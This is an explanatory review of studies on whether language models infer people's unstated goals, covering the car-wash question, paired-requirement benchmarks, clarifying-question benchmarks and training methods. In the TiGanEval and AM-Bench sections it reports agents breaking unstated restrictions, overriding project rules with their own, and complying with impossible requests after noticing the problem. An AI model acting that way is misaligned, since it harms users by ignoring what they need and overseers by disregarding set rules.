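Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the goal and the distance each affect the answer. They used seven open-weight models and three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. Each errand had six phrasings. The researchers didn't let the models write a reply. They added the word "Final:" after the prompt and compared how likely the model was to continue with each answer:

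s = ln(p(walk) / p(drive))

This score is the log-odds of walking, so it is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. Six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question. Across the three errands, those six answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 16 of its 18 correctly.

The researchers then varied the distance d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that worked from the goal would favour driving to the car wash at every distance, so its scores would form a flat line below zero. No model did this. The scores for the car wash fell with distance in much the same way as those for coffee, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. They were simply lower:

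s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

The shift δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. The goal therefore counted against walking, but a short distance could outweigh it. The six failing models did not switch to driving until the distance to the car wash reached a threshold between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for three models.

| Invented model | Errand | 50 m | 1 km | 5 km |
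|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for walking | Coffee | +6 | +3 | −1 |
| | Car wash (shift of −4) | +2 | −1 | −5 |
| Weak preference for walking | Coffee | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| | Car wash (shift of −2.5) | −1.5 | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Goal decides | Coffee | +6 | +3 | −1 |
| | Car wash | −5 | −5 | −5 |

At 50 metres, the model with a strong preference for walking has a score of +2 for the car wash, so it is about seven times as likely to answer "walk" as "drive". The model with a weak preference has a score of −1.5, so it is about four and a half times as likely to answer "drive" as "walk", which is correct, even though the goal changes its score less. Only the third model's score is unaffected by distance when the car has to come along.

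GPT-OSS-120B resembles the model with the weak preference. Its score for coffee 10 metres away was only +0.9, so an average shift of −2.5 was enough for it to favour driving at every distance. Qwen3-4B had the largest shift of the seven models, at −10.1, but still favoured walking because its score for coffee at the same distance was +26.7. GPT-OSS-120B did badly on related tests that required a written answer. In Opper's February 2026 test, it was right once in ten runs. On a broader set of questions by Li and colleagues, it was right only 31.7% of the time when an object had to be at the destination.

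In some models, the shift varies more than "roughly constant" suggests. In Li and colleagues' figures, the gap between the two errands for Qwen3-8B is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances. Correlation compares the shapes of two curves but not their steepness, so it would not show whether the goal weakens the effect of distance. The shift may also overstate the role of the goal, because the coffee prompts don't mention a car, and the word "car" could make "drive" more likely whether or not the car is needed.

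### When the car can stay at home

A better control keeps the car wash but changes the errand. If someone is going there to buy a gift card, walking 50 metres is sensible. A model that always answers "drive" would pass the original question but fail this one.

Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. In each pair, a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the better choice, as when a couch too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each answer. They then compared how often a model chose the more demanding option, such as driving, with and without the requirement. The difference between the two rates is 1 for a model that always adapts correctly and 0 for one that ignores the requirement.

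The table shows results for five of the ten models, as they stood in July 2026. Li and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

| Model | Demanding option, requirement applies | Demanding option, requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
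| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it acted on requirements that weren't there in 18% of cases. All ten models acted on absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so scoring only the original questions would have made them all look better than they were. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the same ratings decided which pairs stayed in the test.

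These results are much better than the car wash question alone would suggest. The models' main weakness is still on questions where something has to be at the destination. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to such questions were correct. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted across the street, the ten models said to drive 46% of the time on average.

Grading can also create errors of this kind. When Li and colleagues gave a GPT-5.4 judge a description of the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the requirement had been removed. Without the description, the same judge made no mistakes on 480 answers.

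### Making the model state the goal first

If a model's answer ignores a goal stated in the prompt, making the model write the goal down might help. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, with the car wash 100 metres away and 20 trials for each prompt. With no system prompt, the model never answered "drive". Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference.

A prompt based on a method for answering interview questions worked much better. With instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, the model answered "drive" in 17 of 20 trials. Facts about the user helped less. The model answered "drive" in 6 of 20 trials when the prompt included the fact that the user's Honda was parked in the driveway at home, and in 19 of 20 when the prompt combined this fact with the interview method.

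What the model wrote under "task" seems to have determined whether its answer was correct. In all 17 correct replies, the task was mainly about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so stating the task correctly makes the right conclusion more likely.

*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, March 2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the structured prompt alone, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo then placed the same four steps inside the system prompt of a real product, an interview coach whose instructions had grown to more than 60 lines. With one user profile the model was right in 0 of 20 trials, and with another in 6 of 20.

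Jo attributes the failures to instructions in the longer prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", that push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. That reply fits the explanation well, but most of the failures don't. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned this requirement, even after giving the answer. The longer prompt seems to have stopped the model from working out the requirement at all. Jo also didn't test the explanation directly by removing the answer-first instructions.

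Neither study included an errand for which walking was right, so the structured prompt may have helped the model connect the goal to the answer, or may simply have made it more likely to answer "drive". Li and colleagues' tests on CORE-100 give some reason to doubt the first explanation. They tried three prompts on four models, asking them to think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved a model's ability to tell apart the version of a question where a requirement applied and the version where it didn't, and only by 0.04. Listing conditions left GPT-5.4's accuracy unchanged where the requirement applied, and made the model more likely to act on the requirement where it didn't apply.

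### Noticing the problem and complying anyway

Walking to the car wash is a poor plan, but some requests can't be carried out at all. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 such requests, including carrying water with a slotted spoon, refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and preventing yesterday's rain by buying umbrellas today. Each request includes quantities, prices or schedules that invite a calculation. They use the term "salience bias" for the tendency to work on such prominent details and overlook what the task requires.

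A model passed if it identified the problem and declined to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. Models passed less often when a request contained more numbers. The researchers revised the requests until a strong model failed them, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

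DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 14.4%, although it was the best of the ten models on CORE-100. CORE-100 offers two options, one of which works, whereas this test requires the model to tell the user that the plan is impossible. A model could be good at choosing between plans and still rarely reject an impossible plan when it is the only one given.

In many of the failures, the model pointed out the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of all cases. Wu and colleagues also report that it complied 86.2% of the time once it had recognised a problem, but that figure excludes every case in which it recognised the problem and declined. Including those cases lowers the figure to about 56%.

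The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were now correct. The researchers conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. That is convincing for these cases, but the models' first replies had already shown that they knew the fact. The retest didn't cover requests that a model had carried out without any sign of noticing a problem, where the knowledge is most likely to be missing.

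Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check first whether a task is feasible helped both models they tried it on. Every task in the test is impossible, so the results don't show whether the instruction would also make a model find problems with reasonable requests.

### Newer models

The original question is now a poor test of new models because it is famous. Many models still got it wrong in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, an undated poll held some time after the February test, in which 22 models said walk and 12 said drive. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, was therefore too sweeping when she said that the question no longer works because "it's been learned". Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, also undated, records a single answer from Claude Opus 4.8, which said drive and explained that the car had to be there, but a newer model could give that answer by recalling discussions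 of the question.

Less familiar tasks are more informative. In November 2026, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested five of the later 2026 models on building a risk prediction for child welfare. It recorded whether a model mentioned the problem with what it was predicting, and whether it then built the prediction for the right target. The table shows how many of 30 runs met each criterion when the prompt gave no hint.

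| Model | Mentioned the issue | Built for the right target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 almost always mentioned the issue but never acted on it. When the prompt supplied context, all five models mentioned it and acted on it in all 30 runs. This is a big change from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually ignored that the car was in the driveway, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The strongest recent models appear to use relevant context reliably when a prompt supplies it, but most of them still defaulted to the wrong target without it.

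Whether a model mentions an issue also doesn't reliably predict whether it will handle the issue correctly. When the prompt laid out the procedure, GPT-6 Astra built for the right target in all 30 runs but mentioned the issue in only 13.

### Following the goal across different wordings

The paired questions check that a model's answer changes when the goal does. A model should also give the same answer when only the wording changes. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025; ICML 2026) combines the two requirements in a single measure. Someone at an airport might ask for a faster way to Terminal B, or say that they have a flight to catch and want the quickest route there. The paper counts a model as understanding intent if it responds similarly to both requests and differently to one with another purpose.

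They wrote 24 kinds of estimation question on subjects such as travel, personal finance and health. Each had 12 versions with different intents, and each version had 10 wordings, which they produced by translating the question through several languages and back into English. They asked for 25 answers to every prompt and divided the variation in the answers into three shares that add up to 1:

- I, the share due to differences in intent
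- W, the share due to differences in wording
- R, what remains when the same prompt gets different answers

Their index combines I with M = I / (I + W), the part of the explained variation that comes from intent:

index = 2MI / (M + I)

Two invented models show why they need both. The first has I = 0.20, W = 0.02 and R = 0.78. Its M of 0.91 looks excellent, but only because its answers hardly respond to the prompt. Its index is 0.33. The second has I = 0.50, W = 0.10 and R = 0.40. Its M is lower, at 0.83, but its index is 0.63 because its answers follow the intent much more closely.

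The real results had this pattern. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in a Llama model with 70 billion and two Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, and the 70-billion model scored only modestly better than the 12-billion one. All five are well behind the best models of late 2026.

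"Intent" has a narrow meaning in this study. Two versions of a tax question might differ only in the person's income, which the prompt states, so the measure is closer to the literal request than to an unstated goal. The measure also rewards consistency without checking whether answers are right. Six of Li and colleagues' models answered "walk" to every phrasing of the car wash question, which is perfectly consistent. The measure would detect their error only if it also included an errand such as the gift card and their answers failed to change.

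### What a wrong answer reveals about the model

A model that says walk may still represent the person's goal without using it to choose the answer. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's comparison also said walk, and they presumably know that a car wash needs a car. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said walk in all 20 of Jo's trials without a system prompt, but corrected itself in 19 of them when asked how the car would get washed if the person was walking. That question nearly gives away the answer, so the corrections show that the model could take the need for a car into account once prompted, but not whether it had represented that need when it first replied.

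Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained probes on the hidden states of two open-weight models to tell questions with an unstated requirement from versions without it. On scenarios left out of training, the probes were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. However, the two versions state different purposes, such as washing a car and collecting a gift card. A probe might therefore detect the stated purpose or its wording, even if the model hasn't inferred that the car must be there.

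They also tested whether the information affects the answer. They ran a version of each question that states the requirement explicitly, copied the hidden state at its last token, and used it to replace the original question's hidden state. In Qwen3-14B, this moved the log-odds by 6.4 towards the correct answer. The replacement had little effect on questions without the requirement, so it probably did more than make the model favour driving in general. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same procedure moved the log-odds by only 0.07, away from the correct answer.

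The researchers call the failure a routing problem, meaning that the model has the information but it doesn't reach the decision, as seemed to happen with some wishes for praise. The result for GPT-OSS-20B fits that explanation, but it also fits two others. The probe may have found something the model never uses for this purpose, or the model may store the requirement at other positions in the text, which copying the last token's state would miss. Running the probes on CORE-100 would help, because its paired questions differ by only a few words.

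Even a probe that reliably found the requirement that the car be at the car wash would provide little evidence about whether the model represents what a person would want on reflection. The driver wants a clean car both before and after thinking about it, and walking seems sensible only if that requirement is overlooked.

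## Asking before acting: hidden goals and clarifying questions

The car wash question contained enough information to work out that the car had to come along. Many other requests fit two or more purposes, and reasoning alone can't show which is right, so an assistant has to guess or ask. Asking is evidence that it has more than one reading of what the person wants, but only if it asks selectively, because a model that ends every reply with a question will sometimes ask a good one by chance. The evidence is stronger when a model asks if the likely readings call for different actions and otherwise does the task.

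### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the woman with the resignation letter has an assistant that can send email, and she tells it, "Sort out the letter to my manager tonight." She may want it sent, or she may want a finished draft that she can send herself. The assistant gives these readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The right action is worth 1 and the wrong one costs 2. Acting at once on the likelier reading is worth

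0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

If the assistant asks and she answers correctly, it will do the right thing either way. Asking is therefore worth 1 − c, where c is the value lost by interrupting her, and is the better choice whenever c is below 0.9.

More generally, let p be the probability of the likelier reading and L the cost of a wrong action. Acting is worth p − (1 − p)L, so the assistant should ask when

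c < (1 − p)(1 + L)

The table applies this rule to four requests, with invented numbers.

| Request | p | L | Value of acting at once | Ask if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the letter or leave a draft | 0.7 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| The same, after she has mentioned sending it | 0.98 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Suggest another word for "happy" | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Delete a folder that has no backup | 0.98 | 40 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

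The assistant is equally sure of its reading in the second and fourth rows, but only the folder case justifies much of an interruption. In the third row, it could offer several words instead of asking, since one reply can cover both readings.

The rule assumes that the person's answer is correct. If the answer is correct only with probability r, whichever reading is true, asking about the letter is worth r − 2(1 − r) − c, or 3r − 2 − c. At r = 0.9 that is 0.7 − c. At r = 0.7 it is 0.1 − c, which is worse than guessing unless c = 0.

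### The rent payment and 500 planning problems

A customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule the payment for the end of the month and charge her credit card, but she doesn't say so. The chatbot immediately pays from her current account, which uses up her money and triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan, in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (November 2026), use this example to explain what it means for a goal to be misaligned. Let G be the goals the person states and G* all the goals they have, including any they assumed the system knew about. Let T(π) be the set of facts that are true after the system carries out a plan π. The stated goals are misaligned if there is some plan π for which

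T(π) ⊇ G but T(π) ⊉ G*

In other words, the system could do everything the person said and still miss something they wanted. Here G contains only "rent paid", while G* also contains "by credit card" and "at the end of the month". A single plan that achieves G but not G* is enough to meet the definition, so most everyday requests are misaligned in this sense. Meeting the definition shows only that a request carries a risk, and the value-of-asking rule is still needed to decide whether that risk justifies a question.

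To test whether language models can find the missing goals, the researchers generated 100 problems in each of five standard planning domains: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), making sandwiches (Childsnack), delivering packages (Driverlog), exploring with rovers (Rovers) and taking images from satellites (Satellite). They removed one to five goals from the robot's copy of each problem. They also added false facts to the person's version of the starting state, so the person's plan wouldn't work in reality. They gave each model both versions of the problem and the person's plan, and asked it to name all the person's goals.

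In one Blocksworld example, the person wants block 5 on block 1, block 3 on block 4 and block 2 in the robot's grip, but the robot knows only the first goal. The person's plan would achieve all three goals, but it could also have side effects the person doesn't care about, such as leaving another block on the table after moving it out of the way. The model has to distinguish the goals from the side effects, which is a small version of the problem of inferring what people want from what they do.

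In tests, none of the four models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B) asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about how they would treat a real user, because the prompt contained the question "What do you think all of their goals could be?" and instructions for formatting the final answer, and nobody was there to reply if a model asked something.

Llama finished few problems within the limits on time and text length, and Mistral finished most of them only in Blocksworld, so the useful comparison is between Gemma and Qwen. Qwen had the best result in the Rovers domain, where it found 75% of the hidden goals but named exactly the right set in only 56% of the problems. The average Rovers problem hides about two goals, and a model with an independent 0.75 chance of finding each would find both 56% of the time. In the bank customer's case, a chatbot that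 accounted for the credit card but not the date would still have failed.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, which another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, answered as the person. They then asked the models for the goals again. The table shows how often Gemma and Qwen named exactly the right hidden goals before and after asking questions, with the same wording for the final request.

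| Domain | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Asking tripled Gemma's score in Blocksworld and helped it moderately in three other domains. Qwen improved clearly only in Blocksworld. The models did not finish quite the same problems in both experiments, so differences of a few points mean little.

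Qwen's gains were smaller than Gemma's even though it asked about twice as many questions, possibly because of what it asked. Fewer than a fifth of its questions were purely about the person's goals, and most of the others were about how the person's plan fitted those goals. DeepSeek, which answered the questions, had the list of goals but not the plan, so it had little basis for answering questions about how the two fitted. Some of its answers also contained false statements. After asking, Gemma added goals that the person didn't have in 33% of its answers, up from 17%, and Qwen did so in 36%, up from 11%.

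DeepSeek often just listed the person's goals, which left the model little to infer. Sikes and Sreedharan acknowledge that this partly defeats the purpose of the experiment. It also shows how far the task is from finding a reflective want, since the simulated person knew every hidden goal from the start and only had to be asked. The researchers set aside what the person would want after learning that the plan could not work. If the bank customer discovered that the chatbot can't charge her card, what she wanted then would be closer to a reflective want than any goal on the list.

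### Agents that are able to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a fairer test of whether models ask questions, because it gives them a simulated user who can answer. The researchers took 500 real software problems and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each, while the simulated user had the full description. Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions, even when the description lacked essential details. The researchers then varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows how often each model asked when information was missing and when the description was complete.

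| Model | Mild prompt, missing | Mild prompt, complete | Strong prompt, missing | Strong prompt, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the strong prompt, Llama asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4 when information was missing, but it asked just as often when nothing was missing, so its questions are not evidence that it had detected missing information. Claude Sonnet 4 asked selectively, and the strong prompt made it more selective. Qwen 3 Coder never asked unless the researchers required it to, although it could then use the answers. Requiring questions improved every model's performance, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full descriptions.

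Some successors to these older models also rarely ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks with incomplete instructions, running 100 sessions with each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *UserBench* (2025) found that many models guess an answer early instead of finding out what the user prefers.

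A model that asks questions may also fail to ask the right ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps in each task that a model cannot fill by guessing or searching. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of database tasks at least once in three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39.3%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On software tasks, Claude fell from 69.1% to 9.4% and GPT-5.4 from 67.3% to 1.3%. Missing a single gap is enough to fail a task, so these drops are steeper than they would be in ordinary work.

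GPT-5.4 asked about only 22.7% of the gaps in the database tasks. Claude asked about 61.2%, but barely half of its questions were about a real gap. Claude also needed to explore the database before it could ask good questions. With only the task description and no database access, it found 11% of the gaps. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

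*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks, each with a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing. It also varied the harness, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. Models asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs on the incomplete versions in three harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. A low rate of asking is therefore weak evidence about what a model represents, since the same model may ask far more often in another harness.

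Models received no replies in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what their questions could achieve by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the missing information was a restriction, such as which files the agent may open, it raised the rate only from 0% to 3.2%. Agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, but broke the unstated restriction almost every time. Some of these failures are hard to blame on the agent, because nothing in the request mentioned the restriction. But they do show that questions are least likely to help with unstated restrictions, because an agent can finish the job without noticing them, whereas it has to stop if it can't find a goal.

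### Why models answer at once

Models may ask few clarifying questions partly because of how developers collected training data. Usually, people compare two replies to a message and choose the better one without seeing how the conversation would continue. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested that this favours complete answers that assume too much about what the user wants.

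Suppose 100 people ask a question about "football", and 70 of them mean the American game. A reply that assumes the American game satisfies 70 people immediately, so raters' labels favour it over a reply that asks which game they mean, which satisfies nobody yet. If the raters could answer the question and see the next reply, that reply might satisfy all 100. The labels would then favour asking, even though what the raters wanted had not changed.

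Zhang and colleagues tested this with simulated users. For each candidate question, each simulated user answered according to what they meant, the model replied, and the researchers counted how many users ended up with the right answer. When asking and answering directly did equally well, they preferred the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions. They then scored the trained models on how well their answers matched those that different users expected. A version of Llama 2 that always answered directly scored 21.1 out of 100. A version trained to ask questions using the usual kind of label scored 28.3, and one trained on the outcome of the second turn scored 32.8. Two other models improved similarly.

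These results support the explanation, but they don't prove that it accounts for the behaviour of commercial assistants, because the researchers didn't have those assistants' training data. The researchers also found that teaching a model when to ask was harder than teaching it to ask. The choices of a version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer matched human judgements of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

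Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. They scored a reply m by simulating several ways the conversation could continue and averaging the results:

reward(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + later turns)]

Here R rewards success at the user's task and an engaging conversation, as rated by another language model, and penalises length. The model gets no immediate reward for asking a question, but it can get a high reward if the answer improves the rest of the conversation. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way raised its score on simulated coding tasks from 9.3% to 13.0%, and on hard mathematics problems from 11.0% to 16.5%.

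The trained model also became more selective on a separate set of ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones and 28% of the clear ones, while the original Llama did so on 16% and 10%. The gap between the two rates therefore grew from about 7 points to 25, which is some evidence that training improved the model's ability to recognise ambiguity. But the trained model also asked many needless questions. GPT-4o asked for clarification on only 4% of the clear ones.

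In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, Wu and colleagues found that the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time taken by 10.4%. Participants rated the model during and just after the conversation, so the satisfaction figure measures their approval at the time. Nobody asked them later whether they were still happy with what they had written.

Developers can also reward a model directly for its questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not been trained on. These studies suggest that models tend to answer at once largely because of how they are trained, and that developers can change this.

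### Users who don't know the answer

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes *TiGanEval*, a set of 64 software and research tasks. Unlike the people discussed so far, the simulated user doesn't know the answer to the assistant's question. In one task, an online checkout keeps timing out and the user writes, "Add a retry module to pay again." The shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction will charge customers twice.

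The user can't mention this problem because they don't know about it. If the agent asks whether there are any other requirements, the user can honestly say no. But if the agent has read the records and asks whether a customer should ever pay twice, the user will immediately say no, which tells the agent what they want. This is a want at what Yudkowsky called short distance. A question can therefore uncover some wants that a person can't volunteer, as long as the agent has found the relevant fact first.

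Each task has five requirements, which the agent can discover from the project's files or by running experiments. The user's first instruction never covers more than two. The table shows how often five of the eight frontier models tested met all five requirements. When an agent failed, the simulated user described a consequence, such as a customer complaining about a double charge, and the agent could try again, for a total of up to four attempts.

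| Model | Full instructions, first attempt | Partial instructions, first attempt | Partial instructions, after four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |

All eight models lost between 53 and 67 percentage points on the first attempt when the instructions were partial. The prompt had told them to treat the instructions as evidence of what the user needed and to ask if necessary, so they did not fail for lack of permission to ask. Liu and colleagues reviewed 100 failures from all the models they tested, including some weaker ones. In 25, the agent replaced a rule in the project's documents with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed the problem. In another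 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

Of these benchmarks, this one comes closest to testing reflective wants, because the right answer is what the user would ask for after learning some facts. However, its designers decided what that would be. That is safe for double charges, which hardly any shop would want, but it would be much less safe for the woman with the letter, since people who learn that a bad manager is leaving may reasonably disagree about whether to stay.

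Some people can't answer a clarifying question because they haven't yet formed a preference. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" but doesn't know what kind of tone when asked. They see an emotional draft, which feels like too much, and a restrained one, which feels too distant, and only then realise that they want something revealing but composed.

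One study simulated users with a tree of preferences, from vague ones such as "includes an animal" to specific ones such as "includes a tabby cat". The users become aware of a specific preference only when the assistant asks about it directly or shows something that fits it. Prompting Llama to help users discover what they wanted lowered its score for doing so in drawing tasks from 45.6% to 40.0%. It mostly asked open questions that the users couldn't answer. Qwen offered concrete options, and the same prompt raised its score in creative writing from 35.2% to 39.0%. CollabLLM did poorly because its training had taught it to rely on clarifying questions.

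The design partly guarantees this result, since the simulated users can't answer open questions about preferences they haven't discovered. Better evidence comes from a study of 75 people doing writing tasks. Those who worked with a model trained by the new method were more satisfied and finished sooner.

### When a question changes the preference

Most research on eliciting preferences through questions assumes that the preferences already exist. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start with a written profile of someone's taste in films. They remove one detail at a time and train a model to ask the question that would recover it. The model learns to ask about broad matters such as genre before asking about particular directors. A simulated user answers from the profile, or replies "I don't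 know" if the answer isn't there. The profile stays the same whatever the model asks, so this method can't show whether a question has changed anyone's taste.

Kim and colleagues allow preferences to develop, but only in one direction. If Iₜ is the set of preferences the user is aware of at turn t, then

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {preferences that the assistant's reply brings to light}

The set can only grow, so a simulated user never decides that an earlier wish was a mistake. The researchers also assume that an assistant can only bring out preferences the user was already disposed to have. They note that real people may instead construct preferences during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what people end up wanting.

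This is most likely when the person has no settled view and the assistant supplies the options in its question. Someone who has hated horror films for years will say so however the question is phrased. The woman with the letter may never have compared her sick pay with her peace of mind until the assistant asks which matters more. Her answer will be sincere, but it may depend on the comparison the assistant chose.

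A question can change what she wants for a good reason, such as by reminding her of a relevant fact about her sick pay. To separate the effect of information from the effect of the questioning, researchers could ask two groups the same questions about sick pay and the manager, in opposite orders, and then ask everyone whether they want to send a letter like hers. If the groups' answers differed even though both had considered the same things, the order of the questions would have helped create the preference. Repeating the final question a week later would show whether the difference lasted.

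A clarifying question can fail to reveal what she would endorse on reflection, and the rule for when to ask accounts for this. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 that she would endorse sending the letter and 0.3 that she would endorse waiting. If it asks, "Do you want to send it?", she will say yes in both cases, because she doesn't know that her manager is leaving. Her answer leaves the probabilities unchanged, so asking is worth 0.1 − c, less than acting without asking. It would be more useful to ask whether she would still want to leave if her manager did, since her answer could differ between the two cases. She would still be predicting her own reaction, though, and could be wrong. Some researchers train reward models, which score a model's replies during training, using dialogues that encourage this kind of reflection.

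## What users approve and later regret

The woman with the resignation letter might have a chatbot polish it, then send it that night and click the thumbs-up button. If she regrets the letter a month later, the thumbs-up will still be on record. Developers train models partly on quick judgements like hers, so it matters how often people approve of answers they later regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for evidence in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude.

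### Beliefs, values and actions

The researchers call an interaction disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or actions that don't fit those values. A chatbot could do all three to the woman with the letter. It could assure her that her manager will never change, without enough evidence to say so. It could tell her that self-respect matters more than a salary, when she has always put her family's security first. And it could write a furious letter that she sends unchanged, although she would never have put things that way.

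Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. People who have accurate beliefs and who judge and act by their own values will mostly do what they would endorse on reflection, so measuring these three things together comes close to measuring what they would want on reflection.

However, a transcript seldom reveals a person's values, so the researchers mainly rated potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such harm. They compare this to a doctor, who has the potential to harm a patient because the doctor controls access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about the illness. Whether the patient comes to harm depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest. Similarly, having Claude write every message to a partner gets a high rating for potential, even if each message is what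 the person would have wanted to say. The researchers counted actual harm only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as an expression of regret or a report of acting on a false belief.

### How the researchers rated private conversations

The main sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Language models read them through a tool called Clio, which shows researchers only totals and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on all three measures and described what the user and the assistant had done. Clio grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative quotes that are not word for word.

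The table gives approximate rates from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| Measure | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
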